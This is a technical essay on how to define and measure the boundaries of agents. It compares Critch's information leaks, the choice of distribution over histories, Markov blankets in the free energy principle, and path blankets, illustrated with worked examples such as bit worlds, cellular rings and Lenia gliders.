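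States outside the support of φ have no effect on infiltration. When p is 0, we could replace the rule for E = 1 with any other rule without changing φ or either leak. In Pearson's simulations, a field that starts with only faint noise everywhere loses its pattern and never forms spots. Neither of his two samples includes such runs, so his correlations apply only to the conditions in which spots persist.

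A system's own behavior can also limit the support. If a bacterium always swims away from a toxin, the support of φ contains no histories in which the toxin touches it, and φ alone does not determine whether its membrane would have resisted. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much this can matter. The environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent receives a noisy reading of the bit.

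An agent that kept leaving the bit unchanged could collect readings forever, and the probability it should assign to the bit could take infinitely many values. A minimal model that predicts the readings after every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states. Baltieri and colleagues connect the environment to a controller that always resets the bit after one or two steps. A model restricted to what this controller can do needs only five states, plus a sixth that marks a departure from the controller's behavior, after which the model makes no further predictions about the readings.

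### Conditions on the transition rule

We can avoid φ by placing the condition on the transition rule itself. For every state of V, A and P, and for any two states e and e* of the environment, we require:

P(v′, a′ | v, a, p, e) = P(v′, a′ | v, a, p, e*)

This condition requires that changing only the environment never changes the probabilities of the next viscera and outputs. The four-bit world fails it whatever its starting distribution, because when V = 0, the next V equals E. A matching condition for the outside requires that changing only V never changes the probabilities of P′ and E′.

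*Infiltration at a step is zero exactly when this condition holds among the states to which φ gives positive probability at that step.* This is because, as shown earlier, infiltration equals the smallest KL error of any decision rule. That error is zero only if some rule that ignores E gives the true probabilities for every e that can occur with the given v, a and p.

So if φ gives every state positive probability, its other details affect only the size of a leak, not whether there is one.

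Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines a boundary through two transition rules, one for the agent and one for the environment. The agent's next state depends on its own state and on a *port*, a function of the environment's state that contains everything the agent can receive from outside. The environment's next state depends on the agent only through a second port. Fagan introduces the starting distribution afterwards, to calculate how probabilities change over time, so the separation holds for any starting distribution.

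Fagan also requires the next states of the agent and the environment to be independent given the whole present state. This requirement excludes the shared coin toss from the previous section. But a port, like Critch's inputs, can be too large. If the port contains the entire state of the environment, then for any choice of agent, the agent's next state depends on the environment only through the port.

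Lewandowski and colleagues use the same type of condition for worlds made of cells. A finite group of cells has a boundary if some other finite group, together with the first, determines the first group's next state. This must hold for every state of the world.

Lewandowski and colleagues use the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its eight neighbors. Any block of cells therefore has a boundary, made up of the cells around it, even if the block is empty or cuts through a moving pattern. The condition does not depend on φ, but it doesn't single out agents either. They obtain an agent by also requiring that the boundary of its internal state coincide with its inputs.

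### Worst-case leaks

The condition on the transition rule gives only a yes or no. To get a number without choosing φ, we can fix v, a and p, try every probability distribution Q over the environment, and take the largest leak:

C(v, a, p) = max over Q of I((V′, A′); E)

This is the *channel capacity* from E to the system, the most information that the environment's state could transmit in one step. The largest value of C over all v, a and p is an upper bound on infiltration at any step under any φ. In the four-bit world this maximum is 1 bit, reached when E is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

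Gao and colleagues propose capacity as a measure of potential influence. It is zero exactly when the rule gives the same output probabilities for every input, so it agrees with the yes-or-no condition. They also consider giving every input equal probability, but the result then depends on how we count inputs. Suppose E has 100 states and only one of them makes V flip. With equal probabilities, the leak is 0.081 bits. If we merge the other 99 states into one, the leak becomes 1 bit, while the capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

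*Maximal leakage*, a measure from privacy research, falls between infiltration and capacity. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Y can multiply the chance of correctly guessing a quantity about a secret X. The maximum covers every quantity someone might want to guess, including those that involve extra randomness.

In the four-bit world with p = 0.01, suppose someone must guess a number that is 100 if E is 1 and a uniformly random number from 1 to 99 if E is 0. A blind guess is right with probability 0.01. Someone who sees whether V flips can guess 100 after a flip and any number from 1 to 99 otherwise, which is right with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/99) = 0.02. This is twice the probability for a blind guess, so the leakage is at least 1 bit. It cannot be more, because V′ has only two values.

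*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that maximal leakage depends on the distribution of X only through its support, so it counts a rare breach in full but excludes one that never occurs. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) adds that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information.

The table compares the three measures, in bits, when V starts as an independent coin toss. In the last row, the switch is weak and flips V only one time in ten when E is 1.

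| Switch | Infiltration | Maximal leakage | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| on in half of all histories | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on in 1 history in 100 | 0.081 | 1 | 1 |
| never on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| weak, on in half of all histories | 0.052 | 0.138 | 0.055 |

The rare switch can take over V completely, while the weak one can only disturb it occasionally. Their infiltration is similar, but their capacities are clearly different.

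Capacity has the disadvantage of counting every physically possible state, however unlikely. The fluid around a bacterium could contain an arrangement of molecules that tears its membrane open. One such arrangement makes the worst-case leak positive, so hardly any physical boundary would be perfect. If we also take the maximum over v, a and p, we include states in which the membrane is already torn, so a healthy bacterium and a burst one get the same score. Fixing the system's present state avoids this second problem but not the first.

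Capacity is also hard to measure. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information partly because the effects of rare inputs are difficult to estimate from sparse data. Observation provides no data on states that never occur, so the transition rule for those states has to come from experiments or theory.

When inputs can be any real number, capacity can also be infinite unless we limit the inputs. Gao and colleagues cap the average squared size of the input, and in practice they set the cap from the observed samples. For such systems, even the environment's potential influence therefore depends partly on which of its states actually occur.

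## Which distribution over histories to use

Critch's definition accepts any trajectory distribution φ, and two choices of φ can lead to opposite conclusions about the same boundary. Boundaries are therefore objective only if something in the world singles out one φ. Critch has a practical reason to want objectivity, since he hopes that parties with very different preferences can still agree on when someone has crossed a boundary, because boundaries depend only on widely shared concepts such as information and causation. But if each party uses its own φ, they can agree about the laws of the world and about what counts as V, A, P and E, and still disagree about whether the boundary leaks.

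### Gliders and accidental boundaries

Dalcy, who writes on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem while reconsidering a plan to search for boundaries with neural networks. The example comes from Lenia, a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in Lenia has a value from 0 to 1. At each step, that value changes by an amount that depends on a weighted average over a wide disc of cells around it, instead of only its eight neighbors. Some patterns, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid.

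Lenia's rule contains no randomness, so φ depends entirely on the distribution of starting states. Dalcy first considers a φ in which a single glider crosses an otherwise empty world, with a random direction and starting point. So little happens in this world that many divisions unrelated to the glider would probably also leak little. Dalcy calls this "accidental boundary-ness".

A richer φ would include bullets that strike the glider, along with other patterns that interact with it. Dalcy suggests that we see a robust glider as a bounded system because we imagine it surviving such encounters. Under this φ, Dalcy expects the accidental boundaries to leak and a robust glider to still score well. Every glider would score badly under a φ concentrated on finely tuned starting states from which everything dissolves into noise. Dalcy finds that φ irrelevant but admits that the judgment feels subjective.

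This is a thought experiment. Nobody has reported measuring either leak for a Lenia glider under any of these distributions.

We can calculate the effect in a much simpler world. The world is a ring of 100 cells, each containing 0 or 1, and every cell copies its left-hand neighbor at each step. A single 1 therefore travels around the ring like a simple glider. Let cell 1 be the viscera, cell 2 the outputs, cell 50 the inputs, and the rest the environment. The inputs are in the wrong place, because cell 1 copies cell 100, which belongs to the environment.

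- *Empty world.* Exactly one cell contains a 1, and every position is equally likely. With probability 0.97 the system's three cells are all 0. Cell 100 then contains the 1 in one case out of 97, which leaves 0.083 bits of uncertainty about V′. In the remaining cases there is no uncertainty. Infiltration is 0.97 × 0.083 ≈ 0.080 bits.
- *Busy world.* An independent fair coin toss sets each cell. Cell 100 is then unpredictable from the system's three cells, and infiltration is 1 bit.

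Exfiltration is 0 in both worlds, because cell 1 affects only cell 2. The misplaced input is equally bad in both worlds, but it is barely detectable in the empty one.

We could try to correct for this by dividing infiltration by H(V′, A′), the total uncertainty about the system's next state. This ratio is about 0.498 in the empty world and 0.5 in the busy one, because one of the two cells takes its value from outside. But the ratio cannot detect an influence for which infiltration is already zero, and it is undefined (0/0) when φ puts all its probability on a single history.

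Bullets in a busy φ can expose an accidental boundary that looks good only because nothing tests it, but they can't expose one that follows from the locality of the rule. Like any block of cells in the Game of Life, any fixed region of a Lenia grid has such a boundary, even if the region is empty. The boundary consists of two rings around the region, each at least as wide as the radius of Lenia's disc, with the inner ring for outputs and the outer ring for inputs. No influence can cross a ring within one step, so both leaks are zero under every φ.

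Dalcy's reason for setting aside the noisy φ already presupposes a distribution over starting states, because calling a starting state finely tuned means that such states are rare. Robustness can also depend on the transition rule. In a variant called Asymptotic Lenia, one glider keeps its shape in a coarse simulation but loses it when the steps in space or time become too fine.

### Distributions the world might supply

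There are five main candidates for φ. The table shows what each implies for the ring with the misplaced input.

| Source of φ | Infiltration in bits | Boundaries are relative to |
|---|---|---|
| actual initial distribution | 0 if the world started in one definite state | nothing, if this distribution exists |
| long-run frequencies | anything from 0 to 1 | the set of states the world can still reach |
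| an observer's credence | 0.080 before locating the single 1, 0 afterwards | the observer |
| maximum entropy | 1 without constraints, 0.080 given a single 1 | the description of states and the constraints |
| stable mechanisms | depends on how often a mechanism emits 1s | a habitat |

Critch assumes a specified initial distribution at the start of time or at the earliest time of interest. If the universe began with such a distribution, φ is a fact about the world. Dalcy allows that our physical world may have one canonical φ that different minds could agree on.

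However, if the universe began in a single state under deterministic laws, there is again only one history, and no boundary leaks. If its laws involve chance, φ contains many histories, but hardly any include a particular bacterium. Suppose the bacterium's membrane exists in one history in a million and leaks nothing there, while the same division of the world leaks 1 bit in all the others. If V, A and P together determine whether the membrane exists, infiltration is the weighted average of the two cases, 0.999999 bits, so even a perfect membrane hardly lowers it.

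We could restrict φ to histories that contain the bacterium. Pearson's simulations of chemical spots were similarly restricted to conditions in which spots persist. But then we have to decide what else to hold fixed. If we hold fixed everything true of the world at a given moment, only one present state remains and the leak is zero again. Critch's "earliest time of interest" leaves a similar choice open, because different observers have different interests.

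The *long-run distribution* gives the fraction of time the world spends in each state over the long run, and its definition doesn't refer to a beginning. A distribution over states is *stationary* if the transition rule leaves it unchanged at each step. If a world is finite and every state can eventually lead to every other, it has exactly one stationary distribution, which is also its long-run distribution. The transition rule then determines φ without input from an observer.

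For example, suppose the switch E in the four-bit world turns on with probability 0.001 when it is off and turns off with probability 0.099 when it is on. Over a long run it is on 1% of the time, since 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.099) = 0.01. With A and P still fixed at 0, infiltration settles at 0.081 bits, whatever the initial values of V and E.

The ring has more than one stationary distribution. Its rule never creates or destroys a 1, so the number of 1s never changes. Placing a single 1 at a random position gives a stationary distribution, and so does setting each of the 100 cells by an independent coin toss. Requiring stationarity therefore doesn't decide between a nearly empty world and a busy one. The same problem arises in Lenia if a glider can cross an otherwise empty grid with wrap-around edges indefinitely.

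The long-run distribution is also difficult to use for living things. If a bacterium dies with probability 0.001 at each step and nothing replaces it, the long-run distribution describes a world without it. Friston's more recent work nevertheless defines his blankets at a steady state. Bruineberg and colleagues note that one of his best-known simulations assumes the system has reached its steady state by the end of the run.

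### Credence and maximum entropy

An *observer's credence* is the probability that observer assigns to each history. An observer who knows only that the ring contains a single 1 calculates an infiltration of 0.080 bits. If she then sees where the 1 is, she can predict every later state, and the infiltration falls to 0, although only her knowledge has changed.

In a deterministic world, different observers would converge on one φ as they gathered evidence, but that φ would assign certainty to a single history. No boundary leaks under such a φ, so the best-informed observers would be the least able to tell a good boundary from a bad one.

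The observer could also be the system itself. Yon and Corlett (2022), in *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, suggest that people and other animals build a "cognitive blanket" out of their beliefs about what they can and cannot control. They propose to test this by checking whether an animal explores more when it is less certain how its actions affect outcomes. Without that link, apparent exploration might be noise. They also suggest that psychosis may distort the blanket. Some patients claim to control things they cannot, and others deny actions they performed.

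This makes a boundary relative to the system's own beliefs, but the psychiatric cases show why those beliefs can't define the system's real boundary. We can call a patient's belief about control a delusion only if there is a fact about control that does not depend on what the patient believes.

A *maximum-entropy distribution* is the most spread-out distribution that satisfies given constraints. With no constraints and finitely many states, it gives every state the same probability. This uniform distribution can reveal any leak the transition rule permits, because every state has positive probability.

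The constraints matter a lot, though. Without constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution for the ring is 100 fair coin tosses, and infiltration is 1 bit. If we require exactly one 1, we get the empty world, and infiltration is 0.080 bits. If we require only that 1% of cells contain a 1 on average, each cell becomes an independent toss with probability 0.01, and infiltration is 0.081 bits.

The result also depends on how we describe continuous states. We can describe a Lenia cell equally well by its value x or by x². If x is uniform between 0 and 1, it exceeds ½ half the time, but if x² is uniform, x exceeds ½ three quarters of the time. Suppose such a cell acts as the switch in the four-bit world and makes V flip when x is above ½. Infiltration is then 1 bit if x is uniform and 0.81 bits if x² is uniform.

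Equal probabilities also make organisms very rare. In the Game of Life, if a fair coin toss sets each cell, the chance that a given block of 25 cells contains one particular glider with a border of empty cells is about 1 in 34 million. Almost all of the score would come from histories in which that block starts with something else.

### Stable mechanisms

Dalcy proposes that φ should result from the stable mechanisms of the world. A Lenia world might contain a gun that fires bullets in random directions, or scarce sources of food. These mechanisms determine what a glider is likely to encounter. Under this proposal, the empty world contains too little to be a good test. The proposal also excludes the noisy world, because no mechanism would produce its starting states.

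We can add a source of randomness to the ring. At each step, cell 60 becomes 1 with probability g and 0 otherwise, regardless of its neighbor's state. After 100 steps, every cell contains the result of a different random draw, and nothing remains of the starting state. Infiltration is 1 bit if g is 0.5 and 0.081 bits if g is 0.01. For a given g, the mechanism determines a single φ, whereas the original ring allowed many.

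A gun in Lenia can't work in quite this way, because Lenia's rule is deterministic. The gun would have to be a pattern of cells, and the apparent randomness of its aim would have to come from its starting state. We would again need a distribution over starting states to know how often it fires in each direction.

Some mechanisms make that distribution almost irrelevant. A roulette wheel with as many red pockets as black ones lands on each color almost equally often for any smooth spread of starting speeds, because a tiny change in speed changes the outcome. If the gun scrambled its starting state as thoroughly, observers who disagreed about how it started could still agree about where the bullets go.

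They would also have to agree on which mechanisms to include. A bacterium in soil encounters viruses and dry spells, while one in a laboratory may end up in an autoclave, a machine that kills bacteria with pressurized steam. An autoclave is a stable mechanism, so we can't exclude destructive histories merely because they are destructive.

Under Dalcy's proposal, a boundary is therefore relative to a habitat rather than to an observer. Once we specify the soil or the laboratory, how often each threat occurs there is a fact that people can investigate and get wrong.

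Dalcy concludes that, unless the world has a canonical φ, we should start from a causal model of its mechanisms and test boundaries by intervening on it. In principle, a φ over fully detailed histories already contains every disturbance that nature produces, so Dalcy considers Critch's definition trivially causal. A causal model is more practical because it shows which disturbances to try.

### Are blankets part of the model or part of the world?

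A similar dispute concerns Markov blankets in general. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish Pearl blankets, which are part of a scientific model, from Friston blankets, which are meant to be actual boundaries of the living things being modeled. They argue that writers often move from the first to the second without justifying the step.

Their main example is the steady-state simulation mentioned above, in which Friston let particles interact in a viscous fluid until they formed a blob. He recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically and treated the record as a network. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the interior and used the network to find their blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane.

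Bruineberg and colleagues object that this procedure attributes a property of the network to the fluid. Friston gave no reason for including electrochemical influences but not the Newtonian forces that also act between the particles. The membrane-like shape is also unsurprising, since the forces are short-range and the particles are close together. The two rings in Lenia enclose any region for much the same reason.

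Bruineberg and colleagues then distinguish two research programs. In *inference with a model*, a scientist uses Markov blankets to simplify calculations about a system. In *inference within a model*, researchers ask under what conditions the part of the model representing an agent infers the state of the rest. Only the second program could settle where an organism ends, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that it needs philosophical premises that the mathematics does not provide.

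In the knee-jerk reflex, both a command from the patient's brain and a blow from a doctor's hammer can activate neurons in the spine, which move the leg. If the brain's command is the internal state, its Markov blanket includes the hammer, because the hammer is another parent of the same spinal activity. But the hammer isn't part of the patient's boundary. The blanket also depends on the distribution. If the doctor never uses the hammer, the hammer's state is constant, so the minimal blanket excludes it.

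Bruineberg and colleagues add that whether variables are conditionally independent depends on the model. For example, a brain scan that averages over many neurons cannot support a model of single neurons. This objection has less force against Critch, whose world states include every detail. But even a complete description of every state does not determine how probable each history is.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 35 commentaries alongside the article, and several defend a closer connection between blankets and the world. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but prefer to place instrumental and ontological uses on a continuum rather than divide them sharply. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, argues that blankets may be more than tools. In his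 view, whether they are real depends on the more basic problem of how physics separates a system from its environment.

In *Markov blankets*, Williams treats the dispute as an instance of the general debate between realism and instrumentalism, although Bruineberg and colleagues had called it separate. She agrees that anyone who takes blankets to be physical boundaries must explain how the formal model maps onto the physical system. But she finds the two categories too restrictive. A realist could hold that a blanket is a real mathematical structure that helps explain behavior, without claiming that it is a physical object.

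Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish literalist, realist and instrumentalist readings of blankets, and consider the instrumentalist reading less problematic but also less interesting. *Nothing but a useful tool?* (2022) replies on behalf of literalists and realists, and argues that instrumentalism is more contentious than Bruineberg and colleagues suggest.

Another commentary argues that a general theory of agents should not be expected to provide a single boundary, and that relying on auxiliary assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason for instrumentalism. This reply is plausible for nested systems, since a liver cell, a liver and a person can all have boundaries at once.

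The choice of φ creates a different kind of plurality. In the ring, the same division of the same world leaks 0.080 bits under one φ and 1 bit under another. We can accept both numbers only if we say which conditions each describes, as with a bridge that is safe for cars but not for trains. The auxiliary assumptions are then not arbitrary, but we have to state them as part of the verdict.

In their response, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues return to whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what commitments they involve and what they can explain. They close by criticizing the indiscriminate use of Markov blankets.

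### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the observer has to make independently. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior in pursuit of that goal. A frame specifies how to judge each of these properties.

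They illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They also describe a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. Its boundary might include the whole network and the random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy can change with this choice.

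The other properties involve choices too:

- *Source of action.* In some cases, one choice of causal variables identifies an agent and another does not.
- *Goals.* We can describe even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. To exclude such goals, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation. It is not adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

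Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they give no formal proof or mathematical definition of a frame. They mention a Markov blanket as one way to specify the boundary within a frame. Since a blanket depends on a distribution, a frame that uses one would have to include φ, or a rule for obtaining it, as well as a list of the system's parts.

Abel and colleagues also call the commitments arbitrary, but their examples don't support a claim that strong. The stick example shows that more than one boundary is reasonable, not that every boundary is equally good. They leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion.

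Velocity is also relative to a frame, but physicists don't regard it as a matter of opinion because they have a rule for converting it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency. Critch's leaks can at least be compared if two people share a transition rule and a division of the world. Each can recalculate infiltration using the other's φ to find out whether they disagree because they assign different probabilities to histories.

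## Independence at one moment, along a path, and from past to future

Critch's two leaks relate the world's present state to its next one. Other researchers also define boundaries by conditional independence, but they compare the inside with the outside at a single moment, over whole histories, or between the past and the next step. The choice of times matters as much as the choice of φ, because the same world can satisfy one condition exactly and violate another by one bit.

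### One moment in a steady state

Friston's blankets belong to his *free energy principle*, which holds that any system with a suitable boundary behaves as if its inside were inferring the state of its outside. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, assume that the world has reached a steady state, so that one distribution over states, P*, describes it at every moment. In Critch's letters, their condition is

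P*(v, e | a, p) = P*(v | a, p) × P*(e | a, p)

Equivalently, I(V; E | A, P) is zero under P*, so someone who knows the boundary's present state learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside.

When P* is a Gaussian distribution, the condition amounts to a zero in the *precision matrix*, the inverse of the matrix of covariances. Da Costa and colleagues give an example in which the outside, the boundary and the inside are one number each:

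| | Outside | Boundary | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Boundary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Inside | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Inverting this matrix gives the outside and the inside a correlation of 1/3, so each carries some information about the other. If we fix the boundary at b, the correlation disappears, and the outside and the inside have the same expected value, −b/2. Da Costa and colleagues interpret this kind of matching as the inside making inferences about the outside.

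The formula involves states at only one moment, so it does not measure how they change. In the original four-bit world, V′ = V XOR E, V and E are independent fair coin tosses at every step, and A and P are always 0. I(V; E | A, P) is therefore zero, and the momentary condition holds exactly. But E, the switch outside, determines whether V flips, so infiltration is 1 bit.

### The equations that accompany the blanket

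Friston's earlier paper *Life as we know it* placed the condition on the equations of motion instead. In Critch's letters, they are:

- rate of change of V = f(V, A, P) + noise
- rate of change of A = g(V, A, P) + noise
- rate of change of P = h(A, P, E) + noise
- rate of change of E = k(A, P, E) + noise

These equations leave out the same four arrows as Critch's diagram, but in continuous time. Critch's definition is therefore closer to Friston's equations than to the momentary blanket.

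*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proved by counterexample that neither condition implies the other. One of the later publications on the principle had claimed that the equations imply the blanket.

A system can have a blanket without satisfying the equations. Suppose V changes at the rate −V − E and E at the rate −E + V, each with independent noise of the same strength. The inside and the outside affect each other directly, which violates the equations. But these effects have opposite signs, so they only make the pair of values circle around the origin. V and E are independent in the steady state, so the momentary condition holds.

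For equations without a blanket, let the outside affect a sensor and the sensor affect the inside, with no influence in the other direction:

- rate of change of E = −E + noise
- rate of change of P = −P + cE + noise
- rate of change of V = −V + cP + noise

Here c is the strength of the coupling. The noises are independent, and each is just strong enough to give an uncoupled part a variance of 1. In the steady state the covariances no longer change, and solving for them gives

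cov(E, P) = c/2

cov(E, V) = c²/4

var(P) = 1 + c²/2

cov(P, V) = c/2 + 3c³/8

For someone who knows P, the remaining covariance of E and V is

cov(E, V) − cov(E, P) × cov(P, V) / var(P) = −c⁴ / (16 + 8c²)

This is zero only if c is zero, because V still reflects earlier values of the sensor, which cannot be determined from its present value. If V is high, the sensor has probably been high for a while, so its present value is weaker evidence that E is high now.

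Weak coupling makes the blanket almost exact. With c = 1, the remaining covariance is about −0.042, compared with 0.25 without conditioning on P. With c = 0.1, the two figures are about −0.000006 and 0.0025.

When coupling is symmetric, the blanket is exact at any coupling strength. Suppose each variable in Da Costa and colleagues' example changes at a rate equal to the negative of its row of the precision matrix times the state, plus noise. The boundary and the outside then affect each other equally strongly, as do the boundary and the inside. The steady state has the precision matrix in their table, so the blanket holds.

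In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues investigated this question for weakly coupled linear systems in general, the simplest class to which the principle could apply. They found that the blanket condition holds only for a "very narrow space of parameters". The condition requires symmetry between perception and action, which is highly unusual in living things. An eye, for example, responds to light from a distant tree but has no comparable effect on the tree.

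Aguilera and colleagues compare the equations to anatomical connections in a brain and the blanket to correlations in its activity. Neuroscientists don't expect these connections and correlations to coincide. Aguilera and colleagues also think conditions that fail in linear systems are unlikely to hold in more complex, nonlinear ones.

Some versions of the principle try to close the gap by also assuming that there is no *solenoidal flow* between the inside, the outside and the boundary. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates through states without changing how probable they are, like the circling of V and E above. Biehl and colleagues showed that this assumption, together with the equations, also removes the direct influence of P on V and of A on E, so the four parts form a chain, E – P – A – V. In such a bacterium, the surface receptors could affect the internal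 chemistry only through the flagella. Biehl and colleagues question whether P and A should still be called sensory and active.

Both groups also criticize the step from blankets to inference. Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample to a lemma in Friston's original argument and conclude that he had not sufficiently justified interpreting internal states as beliefs. Aguilera and colleagues object that the argument replaces the change in a system's average state with the average change at a given boundary state. This replacement ignores the system's history, and they compare it to predicting what one animal will do from the statement that its population maximizes fitness on average.

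Neither critique refutes the free energy principle as a whole. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the formal problems can be fixed, and their objections don't affect models that simply assume an agent that minimizes free energy. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues report in *Causal blankets* (2020) that Friston, Da Costa and Parr have since acknowledged that the momentary condition needs further restrictions on the dynamics. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), a friendly reply to Aguilera and colleagues, discusses an ambiguity they found in the equations for a system's most probable state and argues that they misinterpret the free energy and its minima. Both points concern the inference step, not how often blankets occur.

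### A memory that the boundary no longer carries

Rosas and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the momentary condition, which they credit to Nathaniel Virgo. If V and E are independent given A and P, everything they share must also be present in the boundary:

I(V; E) ≤ I(V; (A, P))

This forbids an agent from remembering anything about its surroundings that its sensors and actuators don't currently reflect.

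Suppose a fair coin toss sets a bit x outside an agent. At step 0 the agent's sensor P shows x. The sensor then goes blank (P′ = 0), but the agent stores what it saw (V′ = V OR P). A and E never change.

| Step | V | A | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x | x |
| 1 | x | 0 | 0 | x |
| 2 and later | x | 0 | 0 | x |

From step 1 on, the world is in a steady state, with V and E both fixed at x and A and P fixed at 0. I(V; E | A, P) is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a one-bit interior, so the momentary condition fails.

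Critch's condition holds at every step. V and P determine V′, so E cannot improve a prediction of V′, and infiltration is 0. The viscera have no effect outside, so exfiltration is also 0. Critch's formulas limit how much the environment can add to a prediction of the system's next state, but not how much information the system already holds.

The objection to the momentary condition also applies to a world that keeps changing. This matters because a defender of the condition might call this steady state unusual, since a different value of x would have led to a different unchanging world. Suppose the outside tosses a new coin at every step and keeps a log of the last few tosses. The sensor shows the latest toss it has received, and the agent remembers the one before. The agent's memory then always matches an entry in the log, while the sensor shows an unrelated toss.

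Another reply is to count the stored bit as part of the boundary. This restores the momentary condition, but most of the interior of an agent with many memories would have to become boundary. A person's memory of a childhood home would count as a sensory or active state in the same sense as the image on the retina.

### Blanket density

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, turns the momentary condition into a graded measure:

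blanket strength = 1 − I(V; E | B) / I(V; E)

B is the boundary and is not divided into inputs and outputs. Possati computes this strength at every point in space, counting variables within a small radius of the point as internal, those in a surrounding shell as the boundary, and the rest as external. The resulting field is the *blanket density*. Possati's main thesis is that agents tend to move toward regions of lower density, where they can exchange information with their surroundings more quickly.

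A graded measure is more useful than a yes-or-no condition that real systems rarely meet, but this one has the same memory problem. In the example above, V and E share 1 bit whether or not we know the boundary, so the strength is 0 even though everything the agent knows came through its sensor.

Possati states that the measure ranges from 0 to 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose V and E are two coins that match 60% of the time, and B records whether they match. Without B, the coins share about 0.029 bits of information. Given B, either coin determines the other, so they share 1 bit, and the strength is about −33. If the coins are independent, the denominator is 0. Possati adds a small term to avoid this, but the result then depends on the size of that term.

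Possati also cites a theorem that weakens the case that blankets are rare. If the couplings between internal and external variables are independent, bounded random numbers, almost all of them vanish as the number of dimensions grows without limit, leaving approximate blankets. As Possati notes, the theorem does not measure how strong a blanket is in a finite system. An organism's couplings are also far from random.

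### Whole histories

Recent work on the free energy principle has moved from states to paths and no longer requires a steady state. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, define a boundary by the independence of whole histories. If V₀…V_T is the complete record of the viscera from step 0 to step T, and similarly for the other parts, the condition in discrete time is

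I(V₀…V_T; E₀…E_T | A₀…A_T, P₀…P_T) = 0

This condition uses the distribution φ over complete histories. It holds if someone with the full record of the boundary could learn nothing about the outside's history from the inside's history.

The remembered bit passes this test because the sensor's record contains x at step 0. Sakthivadivel (2026), in *The Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics of Markov Interacting Particles*, proves a general theorem about why a path blanket need not be a momentary one. Many boundary histories can end in the same present state. Even if the inside and the outside are independent given each history, averaging over those histories can make them dependent. In the memory example, a blank sensor is compatible with two histories, one beginning with P = 0 and the other with P = 1.

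Path blankets follow from Critch's condition if we add two assumptions. *Suppose infiltration and exfiltration are zero at every step, no shared noise affects both sides, and V₀ and E₀ are independent given A₀ and P₀. Then the boundary's history is a path blanket.* To see this, write r for the decision rule and s for the situation rule, each of which may change with time. Because both leaks are zero and there is no shared noise, the probability of a history is

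P(v₀, a₀, p₀, e₀) × product over steps of r(v′, a′ | v, a, p) × s(p′, e′ | a, p, e)

Once the whole record of A and P is fixed, every factor r depends only on the history of V, and every factor s depends only on the history of E. The starting factor also splits into a part with v₀ and a part with e₀. The probability is then a function of V's history times a function of E's history, so the two histories are independent given that record.

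The assumption about the start matters. If the record of the memory example begins at step 1, it omits the moment when the sensor showed x, and the histories of V and E share 1 bit. Similarly, a bacterium's genome contains information about its ancestors' environments that its own receptors never received. A path blanket that covers only the bacterium's lifetime would therefore leak, while Critch's one-step condition doesn't depend on where the record begins.

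### Why inputs and outputs need separate channels

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa first present a version in which the boundary is one undivided part. The inside and the outside affect the boundary and respond to it, but don't affect each other directly, and the noises are independent. They state that these dynamics guarantee a blanket over paths.

Two sides that interact only through a boundary can still have dependent histories given the boundary's history. Let V and E be independent fair coin tosses that never change, and let the boundary B follow B′ = V XOR E. All contact between V and E passes through B. But someone who has B's record knows whether V and E match, and so can infer either one from the other. Given that record, the histories of V and E share 1 bit.

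Sakthivadivel shows how the same problem arises in continuous time. If the inside and the outside both push the same boundary variable, with pushes V and E, the likelihood of its history generally contains a term that multiplies the two. For independence, this term must split into one part that depends only on the inside and another that depends only on the outside. If the variable's rate of change is the sum of V and E, the term contains V × E and doesn't split, so when the variable rises quickly, a low V is evidence of a high E.

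Sandved-Smith and Da Costa then divide the boundary into sensory paths, which the inside does not directly influence, and active paths, which the outside does not directly influence. This division restores the four missing arrows and removes the problem. Sakthivadivel proves the result for *sensor–actuator systems*, in which influence runs in a loop from the outside to the sensors, then to the inside, then to the actuators, and back to the outside. If the noises are independent and the starting conditions are suitable, the likelihood of the sensors' record depends only on the outside's history, and the likelihood of the actuators' record depends only on the inside's history. The two histories are therefore independent.

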